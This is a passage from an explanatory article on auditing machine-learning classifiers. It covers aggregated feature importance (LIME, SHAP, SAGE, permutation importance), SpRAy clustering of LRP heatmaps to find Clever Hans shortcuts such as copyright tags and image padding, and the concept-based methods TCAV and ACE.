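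(1/*α*) × (the word's share of all flags) − (1/*α* − 1) × (the word's share of all unflagged occurrences).

The next table uses their setting of *α* = 0.5 and invented counts, with 1,000 flags and 100,000 unflagged occurrences in total.

| Word | Occurrences | Flags | Square root of flags | Share flagged | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 60 | 7.7 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| broke | 60 | 50 | 7.1 | 0.83 | 0.100 |
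| kumar | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The real lists follow the same pattern. For a model that detects spam among Amazon toy reviews, the square root's list of the top ten words for genuine reviews included "the", "to" and "this". The average's list had "narrower", "mouths" and "obscure". The corrected list had "broke", "waste" and "disappointment", but it still included the word "it".

Mor and colleagues also deleted the top words from the documents and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The average did worst, but the square root did about as well as the correction, so the correction's main benefit may be a more readable list. In a more direct check, adding the sentence "It is just a small item" to every spam review cut the model's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small".

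Auditors who aggregate LIME scores face similar choices. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas propose giving less weight to words that score highly for several classes. According to Li and colleagues, that team found that the best aggregate for two-class tasks was not the best for tasks with more classes. LIME scores may not be very local even before aggregation. *GLIME* (2023) finds that LIME often generates altered inputs that are far from the original, so LIME's scores frequently approximate the model's global behaviour.

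### Measures that are global from the start

An auditor can get one number per feature without starting from individual explanations. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises, which shows how much this model's accuracy depends on that column. Another method trains a new model without the feature, and the rise in error shows how much accuracy a model would lose if the feature were unavailable.

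SAGE divides a model's total predictive power among its features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, use the SHAP formula but define *v*(*S*) as the reduction in average error when the model knows only the features in *S*, compared with always giving the mean prediction. A SAGE score equals the signed average of SHAP scores computed on the model's error instead of its output. The sign is useful because a negative score means the feature makes predictions worse. By sampling inputs and feature sets together, Covert and colleagues needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than if they had explained every case and averaged the results.

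The next table applies these measures to the lender. The outcomes to predict are the lender's own decisions, and each feature is a yes-or-no fact. The last two columns show the results after adding a fact that the rule ignores, whether the applicant rents. For those columns, we assume that everyone in a listed postcode rents and everyone else owns.

| Measure | Debt | Income | Postcode | Postcode, with renting added | Renting |
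|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change when the feature is switched | 70% | 44% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Permutation importance (points of accuracy lost) | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Leaving out and retraining (points of accuracy lost) | 14.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE (squared error) | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

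Permutation importance gives the right result for renting, but it requires running the model on homeowners in listed postcodes, who don't exist. This is harmless for a rule that ignores renting, but a trained network can behave unpredictably on combinations absent from its training data. Conditional permutation avoids such combinations by drawing only values that are plausible given the other features. Here, postcode would never change, so its importance would be zero.

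Leaving out one feature at a time and retraining makes both duplicates, renting and postcode, look useless, because each can replace the other. Removing both would lower accuracy by 12 points. SAGE splits the credit equally between them, so renting gets as much as postcode even though the rule never uses renting.

An irrelevant feature can get credit even if its correlation with a relevant one is imperfect. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, consider an outcome that depends on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6. For an ideal model and squared error, SAGE gives the irrelevant feature 18% of the credit. The faster version that people usually run fills in hidden features without regard to the known ones. It would give the irrelevant feature no credit, but it brings back the unrealistic combinations.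 A global Shapley score is also not automatically a good criterion for choosing which features to keep, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

Whether this counts as distortion depends on the question. In Reyero Lobo and colleagues' example of predicting house prices, floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information. Low scores for both are appropriate for measuring what each adds to the other, but not for finding which features are useful for prediction.

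Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that several of these methods have a common target. With squared error and an ideal predictor, conditional permutation gives exactly twice the score of leaving the feature out. They also argue that ordinary permutation importance is zero only for features that add no information about the outcome beyond the others, because a well-trained model learns to ignore such features. Scientists who use a model to study the world can reasonably assume that it does, but an auditor can't, because the auditor is trying to find out whether the model ignores a feature.

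Measures based on error can also miss a dependence entirely. Suppose a model raises or lowers its prediction by 0.05 depending on a feature unrelated to the outcome. Shuffling the feature leaves the mean squared error unchanged, because the original values were as unrelated to the outcome as the shuffled ones. The auditor can avoid this by comparing the new outputs with the model's original outputs instead of the true outcomes, as in the lender table.

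These measures work well when accuracy is the concern. Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand random sets of features and checked how well the sum of the features' scores correlated with each model's performance. SAGE was the best or nearly the best method on all five datasets, but its correlation never exceeded that of permutation importance by more than 0.003. Scoring features by leaving them out one at a time did badly when there were many of them, with a correlation of −0.45 on images of handwritten digits. Covert and colleagues also shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing data, and the month's SAGE score fell sharply. An auditor could make the same comparison to find out why a model has become less accurate since its release.

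### Confidence intervals

For a fixed model, a confidence interval can be simple to compute. If shuffling the postcode column changes 14.4% of decisions in a random sample of 1,000 applicants, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With 100 applicants, it is about 7 points, which is too wide to rank postcode against income. SAGE's algorithm estimates its sampling error as it runs. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

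Testing whether a feature carries any information about the outcome is harder. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test based on permutation importance. An ordinary t-test gives too many false positives, especially when features are highly correlated. When a feature is left out instead, they recommend comparing the errors of the models with and without it case by case, using a sign test or a Wilcoxon test, which control false positives.

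According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, no established method of statistical inference existed until recently for the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP score. The paper supplies estimators whose errors follow a normal distribution in large samples. For rankings, in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) give procedures that identify the top *K* features with a chosen probability of being right, and test these procedures on SHAP and LIME.

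An interval can't make up for cases missing from the sample. If the rare feature *A* is absent from every case in the sample, and the auditor also uses that sample to fill in hidden features, every score for *A* will be zero. Resampling those scores will then give an interval from zero to zero.

Most intervals also describe only one trained model. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out that inference from a fixed model's SHAP scores leaves out the uncertainty from training. This omission is fine when auditing one deployed model. If the company retrains the model every month, the auditor needs scores from several training runs before making a claim about all versions of the model.

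### Averaging within regions

An auditor can average feature scores within groups of inputs that the model treats similarly, as a compromise between explaining each input separately and averaging over the whole dataset. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) propose this in *Regional Explanations*, partly because they think SHAP and LIME explain single cases poorly.

Amoukou and Brunel's main example is a model with six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If *x*₆ is zero or negative, the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂. Otherwise it is *x*₃ + *x*₄. When *x*₆ is negative, the model doesn't use *x*₃, but SHAP still gives *x*₃ a score. This is because when *x*₆ is hidden, SHAP's average includes cases where *x*₆ is positive and the model does use *x*₃. Ana's debt received a score of −0.07 for the same reason. Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can happen in any model made of linear pieces, a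 class that includes many neural networks, and report that LIME has the same problem.

An auditor who reads a nonzero SHAP score as "the model used this feature here" will be wrong, though one could defend the score as a measure of what each fact contributes when the others may be unknown.

Their alternative, R-LOCO, has four steps:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
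2. For every case, record how much leaving out each feature raises the error.
3. Cluster the cases by these lists of numbers instead of by their original features.
4. Average the numbers within each cluster, and use the result as the explanation for every case in it.

In the six-feature example, taking the two highest-scoring features as the two in use was right 97% of the time for R-LOCO, 41% for SHAP, 53% for LIME and 50% for a single global average. SHAP's 41% is surprisingly low. Under its formula, a feature in use scores 0.75 times its value and an unused one 0.25 times, so exact SHAP scores should be right about 80% of the time. The flaw that Amoukou and Brunel prove therefore probably explains only part of the gap between SHAP and R-LOCO.

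R-LOCO depends heavily on the clustering. On a harder model with interacting features, it identified 67% of the features in use, and this rose to 94% when Amoukou and Brunel supplied the correct groups. It can also fail on very simple models. If the output is *x*₂ when *x*₁ is positive and −*x*₂ when *x*₁ is negative, leaving out either feature raises the squared error as much when *x*₁ is positive as when it is negative, so the clustering can't separate the two groups. Recording the direction of each change as well as its size fixes this case.

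If R-LOCO divided the lender's applicants at the income threshold, the result would be much clearer than a single average. Leaving out postcode would lower accuracy by 40 points for applicants below the threshold, while leaving out debt would have no effect on them. Above the threshold, only leaving out debt would matter, lowering accuracy by 20 points. But because R-LOCO scores features by leaving them out, postcode would score zero in both groups if renting were added to the data.

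Amoukou and Brunel also tested the method on two real datasets by setting the highest-scoring features to zero and measuring how much accuracy fell. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California housing data, it did best for the top three features, but a rival regional method did slightly better for the rest. Clustering the SHAP scores themselves and averaging within each cluster did no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data.

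## Grouping explanations to find a model's distinct strategies

An auditor who wants to average explanations within groups must first find the groups, usually without knowing how many strategies the model uses or which inputs share one. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts a large set of heatmaps into groups by similarity, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of every heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed it to find Clever Hans strategies, which reach the right answer through a spurious feature. The name comes from a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

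### Computing the heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues explained each prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method from the first section that passes a model's output backward to the pixels. Suppose unit *j* already has a relevance score *Rⱼ*. Let *zᵢⱼ* be the amount that unit *i*, one layer below, contributed to *j*. This is usually *i*'s activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. Then

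*Rᵢ* = the sum, over all units *j* that *i* feeds, of (*zᵢⱼ* / the total of all contributions to *j*) × *Rⱼ*.

Since this keeps the total the same in every layer, it gives the conservation property:

the sum of all pixel scores = *f*(*x*), the model's output for the image *x*.

An auditor can therefore add up the scores of the pixels in any region to get that region's share of the output.

The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If *j* has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of +3 and −2, the two inputs get scores of +3 and −2. Changing the second contribution to −2.9 changes the scores to +30 and −29. One remedy is to add a small constant to the denominator. Another is the αβ-rule, which divides relevance among the positive and negative contributions separately. It then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, where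 α + β = 1. The table applies three versions to the contributions of +3 and −2.

| Rule | Score of the first input | Score of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | +3 | −2 |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = −1 | +2 | −1 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | +1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1, so an auditor can't choose a heatmap based on conservation alone. The third version never shows evidence against a prediction.

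### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy usually analyses one class of images at a time, in six steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid.
3. Link each heatmap to its *k* nearest neighbours, which are the *k* heatmaps that differ from it least.
4. Write the links as a matrix called the graph Laplacian, and compute its eigenvalues.
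5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump. A jump after the *m*th eigenvalue suggests *m* clusters.
6. Assign the heatmaps to clusters with a standard algorithm, and inspect examples from each.

The Laplacian has a row and a column for each heatmap. The diagonal holds each heatmap's number of links, and the other entries are −1 for a linked pair and 0 for an unlinked one. We can see why its eigenvalues reveal clusters by giving every heatmap a number and adding up the squared differences between linked heatmaps. The total is zero if the numbers differ only between groups that have no links to each other. The eigenvalues are the lowest totals that successive numberings can reach, when each numbering is orthogonal to the earlier ones and its squares add up to 1. The first eigenvalue is always zero, because all the heatmaps can have the same number. Each further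 zero means there is another completely separate group.

Suppose an auditor has six photos of horses, some of which have a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. To keep the arithmetic simple, we describe each photo's heatmap only by the share of its relevance that falls in that corner.

| Photo | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance in the corner | 5% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 80% | 85% |

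Linking each photo to its two nearest neighbours forms two triangles, one connecting A, B and C and the other connecting D, E and F. The next table shows the eigenvalues for this graph and two variations.

| Links | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Two nearest neighbours | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| The same, plus one link between C and D | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 |

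In the first graph, the two zeros and the jump to 3 correctly indicate two clusters. In the second, the groups are connected, but the jump after the second eigenvalue is still obvious. The numbering for 0.44 gives A and B the value 1, C 0.56, D −0.56, and E and F −1 (before scaling), so the signs recover the two groups. In the third graph, every photo has to take its third neighbour from the other group. No jump is larger than 2, and the eigenvalues no longer reveal the clusters, even though the heatmaps have not changed.

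Linking each heatmap to its *k* nearest neighbours can hide rare strategies in real data. A group of *k* or fewer heatmaps can never be completely separate, because each member has at least one of its *k* neighbours outside the group. Lapuschkin and colleagues set *k* to the logarithm of the number of images, or about 7 for a class of 1,000. They also rescaled the Laplacian to compare classes of different sizes.

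### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos with 20 classes of objects. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. The other was a deep neural network that had already been trained on a much larger set of images. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse photos above other photos) of 80.5% and 81.6%.

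About a fifth of the horse photos came from a single horse-themed website and carried a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew from inspecting heatmaps by hand that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, so the horse photos were a test of whether SpRAy would find a known strategy.

SpRAy divided the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps into four groups. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, it was on the tag, with portrait photos in one group and landscape photos in the other. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photos themselves or the neural network's heatmaps, the eigenvalues indicated only one cluster.

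They then removed the tag from a horse photo, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits show that the Fisher vector classifier depends on the tag, which the clusters alone could not show.

The hurdles are a less certain case. Both models found more of the horses in photos with hurdles, but the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdles. A horse photographed from the front in mid-jump also fills a tall, narrow frame, and the neural network recognised every horse in the group of photos with the tallest, narrowest frames. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. This is plausible, but an auditor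 could test it directly by editing the hurdles out of the photos.

### The padding cue

SpRAy's more impressive result was finding a strategy nobody had suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and found nothing wrong with its treatment of aeroplanes. But the eigenvalues for that class had unusually large jumps, and in one small cluster of heatmaps, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image.

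The cause was the padding added to images before classification. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide photos by repeating the border pixels. Most aeroplanes in the collection appear against the sky, so the padding usually added plain blue bands to these photos, and the network had learned to use the bands as evidence of an aeroplane.

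To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the photos square in five other ways. They cropped the photo, mirrored its edge, or filled the added space with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. On average, all five lowered the aeroplane score for photos of aeroplanes, noise the most and sky blue the least. For photos without aeroplanes, filling the space with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. The increase was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape photos, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait photos, which need it at the sides.

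This is good evidence because the fillings changed the score in both directions, as expected from the cluster. The effect is partial, since the network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself.

### Similar explanations and shared reasons

Explanations in a cluster resemble each other, but this doesn't prove that the model made those predictions for the same reason. A cluster may mix several strategies, or a single strategy may be split across clusters.

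One reason can produce several clusters, as the tag did in portrait and landscape photos. For example, the lender's 260 refusals in the first section follow two rules, but their SHAP scores for refusal fall into four patterns.

| Refused applicants | Number | Deciding fact | Income score | Postcode score | Debt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, listed postcode, low debt (Ana) | 96 | Postcode | +0.42 | +0.39 | −0.07 |
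| Low income, listed postcode, high debt | 24 | Postcode | +0.07 | +0.39 | +0.28 |
| High income, listed postcode, high debt (Ben) | 56 | Debt | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.68 |
| High income, unlisted postcode, high debt | 84 | Debt | +0.12 | −0.06 | +0.68 |

The lender refused the 24 people in the second row because of their postcode, as it did Ana. But the straight-line distance from their scores to Ana's is 0.49, almost the same as the 0.51 to Ben's. Cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the scores and ignores their overall size, puts them closer to Ben (0.67) than to Ana (0.58). A clustering algorithm could group them with Ana, with Ben, or on their own. An auditor who grouped them with Ben and described the group from his case would wrongly report 24 postcode refusals as debt refusals.

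One cluster can also contain predictions made for different reasons. A heatmap shows which region was relevant but not which property of that region mattered. If a face classifier's heatmaps all highlight the mouth, the classifier may be using the smile in some photos and lipstick in others.

A cluster's size doesn't measure prevalence either. Suppose 200 of 1,000 horse photos have heatmaps centred on the tag, but the classifier would still recognise the horse in 120 of them if the tag were missing. Removing the tag would then change 80 decisions, so the prevalence is 8%, not 20%. The cluster also contains no cars, so the auditor can't use it to learn what happens when a tag appears on a car photo.

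### Choices that change the clusters

Ordinary SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so its results depend heavily on position. For example, three heatmaps might each have all their relevance in a single, different cell, one containing a horse on the left of the photo, one a horse on the right, and one a tag. The two horse heatmaps would be exactly as far from each other as each is from the tag heatmap. SpRAy is therefore better suited to features that stay in one place, as the tag and the padding do.

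In Lapuschkin and colleagues' experiments, heatmap grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave much the same results as 20 × 20. Resolution would probably matter more for a model whose strategies differ only in small details, such as whether it uses a bird's eye or its beak, because a coarse grid would put both in the same cell. Weighting each link by the distance between its two heatmaps, instead of treating all links alike, also barely changed the eigenvalues.

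The number of clusters can be a matter of judgment. The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps jumped clearly after both the third and the fourth, so an auditor could defend choosing either three or four clusters. Many auditors also look at a two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps close together, but these maps can be misleading. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared two common methods for drawing them, t-SNE and UMAP, and found that UMAP separated groups more sharply but often split the largest group into pieces, which an auditor could mistake for separate strategies.

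In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the most important choice was which network layer to take the relevance scores from. Scores from inner layers can separate properties that cover the same pixels, such as colour and texture, which is a step toward clustering by concept instead of by position. The best layer varied by dataset. For simple synthetic images, a middle layer separated the groups cleanly, while the second-to-last layer split the main group into fragments. For their other datasets, the last few layers usually worked best.

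Clearer heatmaps did not reliably give better clusters. Delzer and Bender's heatmaps for photos of faces were readable but often clustered poorly, while their rougher heatmaps for the synthetic images clustered very well. They suggest that heatmaps cluster well when they are consistent within a group and distinct from those in other groups.

### Brain scans and skull-stripping

Medical scans largely avoid the position problem, because software can warp every brain to a standard template. Each cell then covers roughly the same part of the brain in every patient, so even an average heatmap is meaningful, unlike the average over ship photos in the first section.

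In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used aligned scans to study skull-stripping, a common preparation step that deletes everything outside the brain. Skull-stripping usually makes classifiers more accurate, but they suspected that it also creates an artificial outline that a network can use. They used 1,980 scans, half from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and half from 201 people without it, matched by age and sex.

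They trained the same kind of network on eight versions of the scans, four showing the whole head and four skull-stripped. Within each set, one version kept the original shades of grey, and the other three turned every point black or white, each using a different threshold. This thresholding removed the contrast between grey and white matter but kept much of the brain's shape.

Accuracy averaged 81.6% on skull-stripped scans with the original greys and between 78.1% and 81.6% on black-and-white versions. On scans of the whole head with the original greys, it was only 71.1%. When Tinauer and colleagues clustered and averaged the heatmaps, the relevance was mostly at the edge of the brain. They conclude that the networks relied on the brain's volume and outline and hardly used its texture.

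The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they look because each came from a different network. They show that a network can do well without texture, but not that the network trained on the original greys ignored it. Audits that leave out a feature and retrain have the same limitation. The heatmaps do describe that network, and those from the original skull-stripped scans were much more like the heatmaps from the black-and-white skull-stripped scans (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58) than those from the whole-head scans (0.13).

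A test on scans from two Austrian studies gives some support to the researchers' suspicion. For networks trained on the original greys, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 72.9% with skull-stripping but rose slightly, from 71.1% to 72.3%, with the whole head. Skull-stripping had also shifted the measured brain volumes in the new data relative to the old, which may explain the drop. But the black-and-white whole-head networks also lost accuracy on the new scans, so skull-stripping can't be the only cause of such drops. A more direct test would move the outline slightly in existing scans and rerun the trained network on them.

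Whether this counts as a shortcut is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so brain volume is a legitimate sign of it, and doctors already use it. But part of what the network measured may depend on the software that drew the outline.

### Scaling up to ImageNet

Researchers initially used SpRAy on datasets with only hundreds of images each. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, has hundreds of classes and more than a million images, so inspecting even a few clusters per class would take a lot of work. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to automate more of the search and measure which classes are affected by spurious features. They applied it to ImageNet, to a collection of faces and to a collection of skin lesion photos.

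They argue for automation because other approaches depend too heavily on the investigator. A person who reads heatmaps one at a time has to spot any pattern themselves, and a method that tests for named features can find only those that someone thought to name.

Anders and colleagues also treat a cluster as a starting point. They take examples with and without the suspected feature, find the direction in the network's activations that separates the two sets, and measure how sensitive the output is to changes along that direction. They can also suppress the direction to reduce the model's reliance on the feature. A person still has to decide whether the feature is spurious, since this depends on what the model is supposed to do.

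They warn that spurious features in ordinary data can be harder to detect than *backdoors*, which are triggers that an attacker plants in the training data to force a particular output. A backdoor has to override the image's real content, but a copyright tag appears alongside a real horse, so the model can use both and may depend on the tag much less. An audit method that finds backdoors could therefore miss ordinary spurious features.

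### Where SpRAy failed

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a much harder problem than the horse photos. In most of their datasets, they arranged the training images so that a spurious feature nearly always matched the label. In one version of each dataset, 490 of the 500 images in a class had the usual value of the feature and 10 had the other. They used SpRAy to sort the images by that feature and compared the result with the true values. The table shows how well it found the groups of 10.

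| Images and spurious feature | Class | Images SpRAy put in the rare group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares, brightness of the background | Dark square | 10 | 10 |
| | Bright square | 11 | 9 |
| Faces, opacity of a watermark | Not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| | Smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Tissue slides, colour tint from the hospital | Healthy | No usable groups | – |
| | Cancer | 11 | 8 |
| Faces, sex of the person | Not blond | No usable groups | – |
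| | Blond | No usable groups | – |

SpRAy gave usable groups for both classes in only five of the nine versions of the datasets. Its poor result for watermarks is surprising, since its original success was finding a copyright tag. But that tag appeared on a fifth of the horse photos and was absent from the rest, whereas every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

Delzer and Bender blame both complicated features and very small groups. Complicated features can cause trouble even when no group is very small. In another version of the tissue dataset, the healthy slides came equally from two hospitals, but only 71% of the slides in one of SpRAy's groups and 65% in the other were from the right hospital, compared with 50% for guessing. A small group is not always a problem. Among the cancer slides in the same version, SpRAy put 11 in the rare group, and 9 of them belonged there.

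Even these results are probably optimistic. Automatic clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps after trying many settings. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could reproduce the results.

In some of its apparent failures, SpRAy may still have found strategies the model used. For the tissue slides, it grouped some images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to appear only on healthy slides. For hair colour, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these groupings as unsatisfactory because they were looking for a different feature.

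The model may also have relied less on the intended feature in the hardest dataset. On new images, the hair-colour model classified about 38% of its worst group correctly, compared with 2% for the squares model, which depended almost entirely on background brightness. If a model barely uses the person's sex, its explanations for men and women won't necessarily form separate groups. An auditor could check both possibilities by changing the background in a sample of photos, then changing the features associated with the person's sex, and comparing how much each edit changes the output.

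## Finding concepts that recur across examples

Heatmaps record where relevance fell but not what was there, so the evidence for one feature can be scattered across positions. Suppose a watermark receives 60% of the relevance in every photo but appears equally often in each of the four corners. In the average heatmap, each corner receives only 15%, and SpRAy would probably return a separate cluster for each corner, as Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*.

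People also misread heatmaps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photos with captions written across the bottom. They then asked 50 crowd workers to judge from heatmaps whether the photo or the caption mattered more to a network. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

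An auditor can instead describe a model's behaviour in terms of *concepts*. A concept is a property a person can name, such as stripes or formal writing, that may appear in different forms across many inputs.

### Testing a concept the auditor can name

Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works on a finished network without retraining it. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the auditor takes four steps:

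1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos. For one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 photos per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped photos.
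4. For each zebra photo *x*, calculate how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along *v*.

The rate in step 4 is the photo's sensitivity to the concept:

*S*(*x*) = (the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations) · *v*.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is positive:

TCAV = (the number of images in the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (the number of images in the class).

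An auditor who replaces the striped photos with random ones also gets a vector, so a high score alone proves little. Kim and colleagues repeat step 3 about 500 times with different random photos and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds* that the published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on random photos. The test removed some spurious results, such as a high score for dots in one layer of a network recognising zebras. But a concept can pass without being important, because 500 repetitions are enough to make an average of 0.54 significant if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

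Kim and colleagues found that two widely used image networks were sensitive to red for fire engines and to stripes for zebras, and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score for grade 1. The network often graded mild cases too severely, and the doctor they consulted wanted it to give these aneurysms less weight. TCAV also did well when Kim and colleagues knew roughly what a network relied on. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the usual classifier in step 3 with a faster calculation and obtains similar explanations.

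### How often and how much

The TCAV score measures how often a concept pushes the output up, not how far. The table gives invented sensitivities for five zebra photos.

| Concept | Sensitivity in each photo | TCAV score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2.1, 1.8, 2.5, 1.9, −0.3 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Grass | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 100% | 0.02 |

Grass has a higher TCAV score than stripes, although its average sensitivity is 80 times smaller. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of the score that uses the average sensitivity, which would rank stripes first. Even this version describes only the effect of very small changes. Schrouff and colleagues point out that following a direction with high sensitivity might raise a prediction from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

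TCAV ignores the size of sensitivities, so it can make an unused concept look important. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly without relying on colour. TCAV still found colour significant in two of the three layers because the sensitivities, though small, mostly had the same sign.

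This problem is worst near the output. In most image classifiers, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. Its sensitivity to a concept at that layer is therefore the same for every image, so a single concept vector can only score 0 or 1. When Schrouff and colleagues retrained the vectors for irrelevant concepts, the scores tended to jump between 0 and 1.

Their alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity, adds up the effect of a concept between a baseline and the actual image. In the simplest version, the baseline is the image's own activations with some of the concept direction subtracted, and the score is how much the output falls as a result. Colour scored close to zero on this measure in the bar experiment. For an ImageNet network's basketball class, TCAV gave a score of 1 to the ball, hoop, floor and jersey, but also 0.91 to race and 0.85 to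 gender. On the new measure, the ball scored highest, and the scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from those for vectors trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the network is unbiased.

### Discovering concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thought to name and illustrate. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, automated the search with a method called ACE, which analyses one class at a time:

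1. Divide about 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, run it through the network and record its activations.
3. Cluster the segments by the distance between their activations, and discard those far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score.

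Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. Thirty people tried to spot the odd one out among six segments and were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts, compared with 97% for human-labelled concepts. Naming the concepts was harder, and on average 56% of participants chose the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they checked contained a jersey. Schrouff and colleagues' measure ranked the jersey below the ball, but they used a different network, so the two results don't contradict each other.

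Ghorbani and colleagues also tested the concepts by editing images. Keeping only the five most important concepts of a class preserved about 80% of the network's accuracy, while removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. They then scattered segments of a class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. For 20 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these collages. This is good evidence that it needed the local patterns much more than their arrangement.

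Step 3 can discard the rare strategies an auditor is looking for. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in only one photo of a police van, which ACE would discard as unrelated to the class. It would also discard a copyright tag that appears in one photo out of 50. ACE's fast segmentation method also sometimes combines several objects into one segment. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, 2025) describes a method that uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and masks the rest of the image in a way that adds less noise. People found its explanations more precise than those of earlier methods.

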